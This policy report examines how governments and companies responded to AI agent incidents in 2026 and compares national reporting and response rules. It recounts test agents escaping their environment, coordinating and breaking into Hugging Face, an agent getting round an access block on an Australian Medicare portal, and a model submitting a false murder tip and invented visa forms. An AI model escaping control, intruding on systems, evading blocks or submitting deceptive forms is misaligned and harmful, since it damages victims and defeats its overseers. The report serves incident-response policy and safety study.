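# Multi-agency response to serious AI incidents: who must attend and what calls them out

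## What is a standing response arrangement, and how were the 2026 incidents handled?

A standing response arrangement is an agreement, made before an emergency, on who will respond together, what each member will do, how to reach them at any hour and what starts the response. Governments have playbooks of this kind for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and channels for coordinating in a nuclear crisis. Almost nothing comparable exists for artificial intelligence, according to The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit.

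An incident in July 2026 shows what such an arrangement would be for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out computer tasks by themselves. Some of the agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Hugging Face noticed the intruders, shut them out, hired forensic specialists and contacted law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but it did not realise they were its own until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off their access.

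### The basic terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, through misuse, malfunction or actions nobody told it to take. An emergency is an incident in which the harm is still spreading or about to begin, and a delay of hours matters. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines preparedness as work to predict, detect or prevent "time-sensitive" emergencies. Its scenarios are an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign theft of a powerful model, and users who get round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. By this standard of urgency, most of the events of 2026 were incidents but not emergencies.

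A responder is an organisation with a recognised role in dealing with an emergency, such as a fire service or a national cyber agency. The lead agency is the government body responsible for coordinating the other responders. Australia's National Office of Cyber Security was the lead agency in 2024, when hackers stole data on about 12.9 million people from MediSecure, an electronic prescription company. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident*, the office learned of the theft on 15 May, coordinated the response across government and formally ended that coordination on 30 September.

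A call-out is the message that requires members to join a response, in person or by secure link. Members must comply only if they have a duty to attend, meaning a binding obligation under a law, licence, contract or signed agreement; otherwise the call-out is a request. A declaration is a formal decision by a named person or body that an incident has reached a defined level. Its consequences are fixed beforehand, for example that a ministry gains the power to give orders. A call-out can be sent long before a declaration is made.

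### Reporting, response and investigation

People often confuse reporting, response and investigation when they discuss AI incidents. Reporting means telling an authority what happened, response means acting together while it is still possible to limit the harm, and investigation means learning afterwards why it happened.

California, New York and the European Union now require AI companies to report certain incidents, but "reporting is not response", as The Future Society puts it. A company can file a complete and truthful report with an office that has no power to act on it and no list of people to call. A response needs people who can stop a test, cancel stolen passwords or take down a website, all available at the same time.

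METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) illustrates the difference between response and investigation, because the investigators began their first visit to OpenAI on 29 July, sixteen days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the break-in. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

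OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and its agreement with the investigators limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR took no payment and stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans for repair. METR's work is therefore strong evidence on why the agents attacked, but almost none on how well people responded, which matters most here. In late July, the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents and open the worst to independent study of their root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent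 root cause investigations*. Those steps would help prevent another break-in but would do little for a company while one is under way.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest account of the response is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI is describing its own conduct, and METR did not check the report, but it includes much that reflects badly on the company. Hugging Face, the victim, gave its account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, when it did not yet know who was behind the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, combined what the two companies had said by the end of the month.

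| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew or joined | Who was missing, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents probing its research network; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's on-call responders | Anyone with a wider view of the agents' behaviour; the agents keep their foothold for eight more days |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds an internal software service under the agents' control, takes it offline, closes the gaps it knows of and resumes cyber tests | OpenAI; from 6 July JFrog, which makes the software | OpenAI's response leaders do not grasp that the agents are working together; agents reach the internet again on 8 July |
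| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face over a weekend; Hugging Face detects them and cuts off their access | Hugging Face | OpenAI, which could have switched the agents off; they run code on 41 servers and copy four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the break-in public | Outside forensic specialists; law enforcement (agency and date not given) | The agents' owner; AI companies whose models refuse to help with the analysis |
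| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Both companies | Nobody connects the attack with OpenAI's tests |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI; staff begin to stop the tests five and a half hours later | OpenAI | Hugging Face's evidence; agents meanwhile move deeper into OpenAI's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and gets in touch; the companies match their evidence | Both companies | The link comes nine days after the first break-in |
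| 21–25 July | OpenAI goes public and shuts down the main model involved | The security firm CrowdStrike, outside lawyers, JFrog | Owners of other services that the agents had entered; on 28 July OpenAI was still promising to notify them |

The two companies finally connected their findings by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found passwords that Hugging Face recognised as ones it had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own records. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed that address. If it was before 17 July, the companies were in contact for three days while Hugging Face had evidence of the link and OpenAI did not know there was a link to look for.

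Hugging Face suffered little further harm in the week between 13 and 20 July because it had already shut the intruders out. OpenAI suffered more. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found digital keys that the earlier agents had left behind, used them to regain administrator rights and then reached OpenAI's cloud systems. A warning on 13 or 14 July might have prompted a search for those keys. OpenAI treats these events as separate from the Hugging Face attack, which is fair because the causes differed, but the keys came from the same episode.

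Little is publicly known about government involvement. Hugging Face wrote that it had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, but it did not name them or give the date. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the inquiry said OpenAI noticed its agents' attack only after someone had notified the FBI. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini. If the Reuters account is right, the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI did, possibly while it was still under way, and no one has said publicly what the FBI did with the information.

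Hugging Face's staff first tried to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, which blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. Forlini identified them as models made by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The staff switched to a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would normally take days. The refusals seem to have caused only a short delay, and Hugging Face saw an advantage in keeping the stolen passwords in-house. A smaller victim without the hardware to run such a model would have been worse off. Anthropic had no way to tell a defender from an attacker in the middle of an incident, but it could have had one if somebody had settled beforehand who the defenders were.

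Hugging Face also had delays. Several of its security tools detected signs of the intruders, but nobody ranked the alerts as urgent during the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report by the IT firm noze. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

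### The Medicare portal

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack and the risks of AI agents. Neither the agency nor OpenAI knew at the time that another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website five weeks earlier.

The agent had been looking up public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, it got around the block. It read aggregate statistics and internal file names and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and texts, tabled in parliament by a minister, to trace what followed. These records make the government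 side of this response the best documented of the year. The dates below are Australian. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the breach on 18 June and is the source for the dates of OpenAI's discovery and the notice to the Signals Directorate.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew or joined | Who was missing, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal in the early morning | Nobody | Both OpenAI's monitoring and the government's fail to notice |
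| 11–12 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing past agent activity | OpenAI's security team | Services Australia, which runs the portal and does not know it has a flaw |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public, at 2.42 am | Nobody reads it | The agency's security staff, who lose a day and a half |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, on a Friday afternoon | Services Australia's cyber team | Its executives, who hear on Monday |
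| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | The Australian Signals Directorate | The national coordinators |
| 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government, nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | Four more days pass with the Signals Directorate informed and the coordinators not |
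| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces the breach | A new taskforce | The public learns 97 days after the event |

The National Office of Cyber Security had coordinated the MediSecure response two years before, so Australia had a lead agency with recent experience, but OpenAI's message went elsewhere. Part of the fault was OpenAI's. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to its chief executive about both the wait and the use of a public mailbox. But once Services Australia had read the email, the government was responsible for the further delay in reaching the national coordinators. Albanese has accepted some of this, as the inquiry will also examine why government systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

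Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the US government keep at least one hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. With a similar hotline in Canberra, OpenAI's email would not have sat overnight in the tip-off inbox. The company, which is American and had no obvious contact in the Australian government, would also have had a number to call.

The delay did little known damage. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's visits to three other Australian sites had been normal use of public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the delay left a government website exposed for 30 days, because OpenAI knew of a security hole that the website's owner did not know about. It also created a political problem for the response. The tabled messages show that government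 staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. An arrangement that settled in advance who speaks first would have spared them that worry.

### Claude on government websites

In the third case, on 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page inviting tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted the page's form, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms, as the company acknowledged in a passage in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

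The Polish broadcaster RMF24, citing Axios, reported that Claude also filed invented visa applications on the US State Department's website and that officials processed none of them. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes forms sent to a government website that Anthropic did not name. This may be the same event, but neither account confirms it. The Philadelphia dates in the table come from the police, as reported by The Pulse of NH and by Hindustan Times in *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*.

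| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew or joined | Who was missing, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude sends the false tip; the police website's filter marks it as spam | Nobody | Anthropic's monitoring; no detective sees the tip, so nobody wastes time on it |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers a series of incidents, among them the visa applications | Anthropic | The State Department, until Anthropic notifies it (RMF24 gives no date for the forms or the notice) |
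| 28 September | Anthropic finds the false tip and ends the test process that produced it | Anthropic | The Philadelphia police, for nine more days |
| 7–8 October | Anthropic tells the police and meets them the next day | Philadelphia police | With the tip in the spam folder, little is left to do |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report | Each affected agency and the White House, which Anthropic had notified | No separate cost apparent |

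Anthropic told the White House as well as the agencies concerned, so in this case the centre of government did not have to wait for a local office to pass the message up. The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, responded that notifying victims and repairing harm is a national security duty, and that it would not tolerate late reports. (US agencies have used "super intelligence" for AI in general since an order of 29 September, so the name does not imply a new level of capability.) RMF24 noted that the task force attached no penalty. The task force addressed reporting and repair, but did not specify who should act together if the next form does some harm before anyone finds it.

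Of the three cases, this one is the weakest evidence about response, because there was hardly anything to respond to. If a false tip had passed the filter, the police might have spent days on it, and the only people able to tell them it was invented would have been at a company that did not yet know it had sent the tip.

### Which delays could an arrangement have shortened?

The dates show roughly how long the developer took to learn what its agents had done, and how long the news then took to reach people who could use it.

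| Case | From event to developer's discovery | From discovery to telling the victim | From telling the victim to reaching national coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | Not known |
| Medicare | 54 days | 30 days | 9 days |
| Philadelphia | 72 days | 9 days | Anthropic briefed the White House itself |

Most of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases came from late detection. A list of responders cannot shorten that delay directly, because someone has to notice an incident before anyone can be called out. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), drew the same lesson from the summer's incidents. He said in an NCSC statement that developers need real-time oversight as well as clear response plans, because finding out afterwards is not enough.

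A warning about one incident can still speed up the discovery of others. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review it had begun because of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber tests that day when it saw signs of trouble. In that review, Anthropic found three earlier break-ins, separate from the October cases, the earliest of them from April. An arrangement that alerted every developer on the day of a confirmed incident, and asked each to search its logs, might have led to such reviews sooner. It is hard to say how much sooner, because OpenAI had to search the records of billions of agent runs, and the Philadelphia tip, which Claude had sent five days before Anthropic's review began, went undiscovered until late September.

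News of the Medicare breach reached the Prime Minister's office 39 days after OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI said it spent 30 of those days "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because people will soon stop responding to a developer that raises the alarm over every odd log entry. But in those 30 days OpenAI had not told the people best placed to validate the breach. Services Australia, starting from a single email, began its checks on a Monday and had confirmed the flaw by the Tuesday. A named contact on each side and an agreed deadline for a first, provisional call could have cut most of the 39 days, and would have taken very little to set up.

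A phone list would probably not have been enough in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI knew by 17 July that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. It was running cyber tests with AI agents at the time and had twice caught them misbehaving, but it still did not suspect its own involvement. An earlier alert would probably not have changed that. Comparing two sets of technical evidence revealed the connection, and a standing arrangement can require that comparison from the first day, whether or not any member yet believes it is involved.

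The most damaging delay of the year came before the attack, when there was no victim to notify. Had OpenAI stopped its tests on 27 June, or kept them stopped after 5 July, the attack of 11 July would very likely not have happened. Those decisions were internal to OpenAI, and whether such signs should bring in outsiders is a question of where to set the threshold. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. In a post-mortem of the attack, security chiefs call for every agent to have a named human owner and someone authorised in advance to shut it down, according to SANS, a cyber security training institute. OpenAI is now drawing up severity levels and deciding who may pause a test. Its plan also provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves OpenAI to decide when to notify them.

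## What have governments set up so far?

Whether OpenAI may keep that choice depends on the law in each jurisdiction. By December 2026 several governments had given AI companies somewhere to report incidents, and a few had made reporting compulsory. Duties to attend are much rarer, and the few that exist come from general laws on emergencies or critical infrastructure, which legislators wrote without AI companies in mind. The questions for each government are who receives an alert, who coordinates the response, whom the plans name as participants, and which of them the law binds.

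### The United States government

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that responded to Anthropic's October report, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection regulator), Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management (the government's human resources department) and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The announcement, printed in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies as outsiders the group will consult. None of the four leaders runs an agency that helps the victims of a break-in, such as the FBI or CISA, the civilian cyber security agency.

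The group's role under its charter is mainly advisory. Its members are to review how companies report breaches and hacks, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under agencies' existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members adopted the charter on 15 October, which started the clock. That puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. The group will exist for only 120 days, according to the White House's account of the meeting, summarised in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Unless the President renews it, the group will disband at about the time it finishes designing the reporting system, and another agency will have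 to respond to the reports.

Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Michael's task is to develop ways for AI companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and other problems, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton also wants the process to help companies and agencies coordinate their responses, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The progress officials have described since then is on reporting. At the task force's 12 November meeting, Michael discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cyber security information, according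 to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

The task force has also announced what looks like a legal duty. Its statement of 9 October described notification and repair as not optional. The statement came a day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications (20 in all, the last in August). Axios, which had the statement first, called it a mandate in the headline *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). But the statement carried no penalty, and it named no enforcement mechanism, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force's first meeting, six days after the statement, discussed no new laws or rules. On 17 October Clayton cited the visa forms as a reason why the task force was considering mandatory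 reporting, which suggests that reporting was not yet mandatory.

The October statement is therefore best read as political pressure, which can work. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing by AI companies, and both have broad powers that a company would not want to test. Clayton also said the government had "immediately told" Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. That instruction is the closest thing to a call-out that US officials have described. Clayton mentioned no law that obliged Anthropic to comply, and the most recent of the visa forms was by then more than five weeks old.

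AI companies have also made commitments. In late September their chief executives signed a White House accord that Trump calls "morally binding". On 3 December officials met six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. One aim of the controls is to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, so they might prevent another incident like July's. None of the published milestones commits a company to respond when another company's systems are under attack.

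Michael has defended this light approach. On 4 November he promised that the task force would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI companies, and warned that "535 legislators" might otherwise write rules that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A more practical argument for the approach is that officials can revise a voluntary arrangement in weeks, which is useful while everyone is still learning what AI incidents look like. But a company will follow a voluntary arrangement only while it finds it convenient, and its lawyers are most likely to advise silence during a bad incident.

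### The voluntary practices and the older cyber plans

The government's standards institute (NIST), its signals intelligence agency (NSA) and CISA published the most detailed federal text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), on 16 October. It offers ten voluntary practices to companies that train or test AI agents, grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ExecutiveGov traces the document to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which asked NIST to add AI to existing incident response doctrine. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes the document's emphasis on models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards, and several of the summer's incidents did begin in tests.

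The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not an outsider is harmed. A near-miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. By these definitions, the probing that OpenAI's monitoring tool detected on 27 June was at least a near-miss. The definitions do not cover misuse. If a criminal tricks an agent into attacking a hospital, the event falls outside the main definition because the agent has followed an instruction. The theft of a model by a foreign state also falls outside it.

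Some of the practices would have helped in July. Under these, companies should have a fast way to stop their agents, run drills, score the severity of incidents and give outsiders a channel for reporting trouble. The agencies left a common severity scale for future work, so two companies may rate the same event differently. A separate reporting channel at each company is also little use to a victim who cannot tell whose agents are attacking, as Hugging Face could not.

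The order of the stages is also awkward, because coordination with affected parties and notice to the government come under "Report", the fifth stage, after recovery. "Respond" consists of gathering evidence and shutting agents down, which a company can do alone. The agencies tell companies to consult all ten practices throughout an incident, but a company that worked down the list in order would compare evidence with the victim last.

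An AI break-in is also a cyber attack, and the United States has an older plan for those. A draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (CISA, 2025) divides the work into four lines of effort: asset response (helping the owners of damaged systems), threat response (pursuing the attacker), intelligence support, and the affected organisation's own response. A 2016 presidential directive puts CISA in charge of asset response, the FBI in charge of threat response, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in charge of intelligence support. CISA encourages companies to read the plan and build it into their own planning, but does not require them to take part in a response. The four lines also fit an AI incident imperfectly. In July, OpenAI would have belonged under two of them, as the source of the threat and as the owner of a network that its own agents had entered.

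CISA also published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. It describes what AI companies and their customers might voluntarily tell the agency about attacks and weaknesses, and how the agency will use the information. The playbook mostly covers AI systems that come under attack, rather than AI systems that attack others. Voluntary sharing partly depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which expires in December 2026. CNA explains that the Act protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. Without it, two companies in the position of OpenAI and Hugging Face might need legal advice before comparing server records.

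The Justice Department now also has a Super Intelligence Task Force, whose members include the FBI. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is the department's main point of contact for Clayton's group. So if a victim tells the FBI about an attack by unknown agents, the news now has an obvious route to the White House. But the task force's job is to organise prosecutions and civil cases, and the department's other offices need to tell it about new investigations only when it asks.

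A better sign of what Washington can do came on 2 December, when three federal bodies announced that US AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They said officials and the companies had jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. The government is now bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip makers and infrastructure operators to speed up repairs, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). That is close to the membership an AI response would need, and officials assembled it by invitation. But the companies had volunteered the news and nobody was losing systems by the hour, so this is weaker evidence than a response to an urgent incident, or to one that embarrassed a company, would be.

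### California and New York

The binding duties specific to AI come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier developers") to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

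The 15-day reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The office is well suited to receive them because it staffs a warning centre day and night and has long practice in getting agencies to work together. The Act requires it to collect and review the reports and allows it to pass them to other agencies. But the Act does not require the office to convene anyone, and a developer that has filed a report has no obligation to do more if the office calls back.

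The Act also misses much of what happened in 2026. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if it fit the fourth kind.

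New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. Reports go to a new office within the state's financial regulator. The Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

California may soon tighten its rules. On 18 November, a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and widening incident reporting, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Under the panel's proposals, developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown if a company refuses to act. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that each company's plan for containing its models would have to be verified. Legislators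 can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

If the law had covered the Medicare case, a 48-hour limit would have alerted a government about four weeks before the email to Services Australia. But that would have been California's government, and someone there would have had to know whom to contact in Canberra. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with once everyone works from a shared factual record. A shared record helps more with the next incident than with the current one.

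### The United Kingdom

On 12 October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that three bodies would together "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. They are the digital ministry, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine reported that many details were still undecided. The three make a reasonable core because the Centre handles serious cyber attacks, the Institute knows the models and the ministry can take a proposal to Parliament. Narayan did not name any AI companies or compute providers (firms that rent out the data-centre hardware that models run on), or say which of the three would lead.

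The AI Security Institute's role depends on access that Britain does not control. The Trump administration had blocked non-US testing bodies from examining frontier models, and it was October before Narayan could report that the institute had resumed its work, on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If an incident had involved one of the blocked models, British responders would have had to learn about the model from its developer during the incident.

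The government plans to create new legal duties through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025 and which was still not law when Narayan spoke eleven months later. As introduced, the bill would require operators of essential services, large data centres and major IT contractors to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre of a significant incident within 24 hours and to send a full report within 72 hours. This duty would cover some compute providers but not the developers of the models running on their machines. Narayan promised amendments on loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily restore it. The amendments would cover how serious incidents and near misses are reported and how serious AI incidents are reviewed afterwards. Narayan did not list joint response among the subjects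 for the bill.

Neal Swaelens, who runs the firm Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the success of such rules would depend on which organisations they cover and how they define "frontier" and "incident". Like Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre, he wanted companies to monitor their agents in real time. A 24-hour limit that starts when a company notices an incident doesn't make the company notice it any sooner, and that can take weeks.

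In a very severe incident, ministers would use general emergency arrangements, namely COBR, the government's crisis committee, and the Civil Contingencies Act. The Act gives planning duties to emergency services, councils and utilities, but not to AI developers as such. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The committee could decide which department leads. Until it does, a company in OpenAI's position could plausibly call any of several British bodies, with no official guidance on which to choose.

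### The European Union

The EU has the broadest legal duty to report incidents, and it applies to two groups of companies. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or recruitment, must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Providers generally have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

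The two duties have different start dates. The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (World Internet Conference, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, 2026), and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal would not change the duty on frontier developers, which is the one that matters for incidents like those of 2026.

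Companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the code sets firmer deadlines for general-purpose models. A signatory has two days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cyber security breach, which includes a model copying itself out of its developer's control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, so it still has the reporting duty in the Act but is not bound by the code's deadlines. Incidents in testing are a harder case because the Act mainly concerns models on the European market. Several of the 2026 incidents involved models or agents that the public could not use.

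Once a report arrives, the AI Office can demand information, examine the model and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, so the Office need not wait for the company to report it. These powers are strong for dealing with one company at a time, but the Act does not make the AI Office the coordinator of an emergency or list responders. A large cyber attack would bring in EU-CyCLONe, a separate network of national cyber crisis agencies that does not include AI developers, and somebody would have to connect the two during the incident.

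### China

In February 2025, China's Party leadership and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a revised National Emergency Response Plan that includes AI security among the risks to prepare for. The State Council, led by the Party, directs the response to the most serious emergencies, specialised command bodies deal with particular kinds, and local governments handle the rest. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would most likely coordinate the response to an AI incident, as it already does for cyber attacks.

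The regulator's reporting rules are the fastest of the five. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a cyber incident above a set severity, and most other network operators have had four. The regulator also runs a reporting hotline, 12387, much like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed for the United States. But the duty to report falls on the operator of the affected network. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into somebody else's servers, the victim would have to report within hours, while the company that could stop the agents might have no such deadline.

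China also comes closest to imposing a duty to attend. Its Emergency Response Law obliges companies, other organisations and citizens to take part in responding to emergencies. This general duty does not specify which of an AI developer's engineers must join, how fast, or with what authority to switch a model off. But an official who calls a Chinese developer during an emergency has legal backing for the request, which an official in Washington or London may not have.

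Outsiders cannot easily judge how any of this works in practice. Chinese officials evidently think more work is needed. According to the World Internet Conference study, the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 called for better early warning and emergency response, and for international crisis-management mechanisms.

### Australia

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework assigns a lead minister and a coordinating agency to each main type of hazard, from bushfires to cyber attacks. The September 2024 edition has no separate entry for AI. The National Office of Cyber Security coordinates the response to cyber incidents. It heard of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

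The case for adding AI to the framework rests on those nine days. Services Australia treated OpenAI's message as a technical problem to confirm with the Signals Directorate. Its staff would have learned from an entry for AI that an agent acting on its own was also a matter for the national coordinators, which might have saved four of those days. They might also have overlooked that entry, since the Medicare incident was a cyber incident and they overlooked the entry the framework already had for those. The case is stronger for AI incidents in which nobody breaks into anything, such as the examples in the US agencies' October practices: agents that move money without authority, contact outsiders, or operate physical machinery in ways nobody approved. The framework has no obvious entry for an Australian official to look up in these cases.

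Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a cyber attack within 12 hours if its impact is significant, and within 72 hours if it is less serious. The Cyber Security Act 2024 also restricts how the government may use information that a company volunteers to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, which makes it safer for companies to speak up early. Neither the reporting rule nor the Act imposes a duty on a foreign developer whose agent enters an Australian website.

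A developer that needs to report an AI incident to the Australian government must still work out for itself whom to tell, until the government's taskforce and inquiry on the Medicare breach produce a permanent arrangement.

### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has made the widest comparison so far. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance did most of the writing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the project. They used public documents to rate 24 countries on 22 indicators, each with five tiers from S (the highest) to D. Tier S or A means a country has "relatively stable arrangements". The countries include the United States, Britain, China and Australia, with France, Germany and Italy representing the EU. The study gives no overall scores or rankings, and it uses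 evidence only up to 31 August 2026, before most of the American and British steps described above.

| What the researchers looked for | Countries in tier S or A, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Emergency response, coordination, recovery and review | About 10 |
| Cross-border alerts, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |

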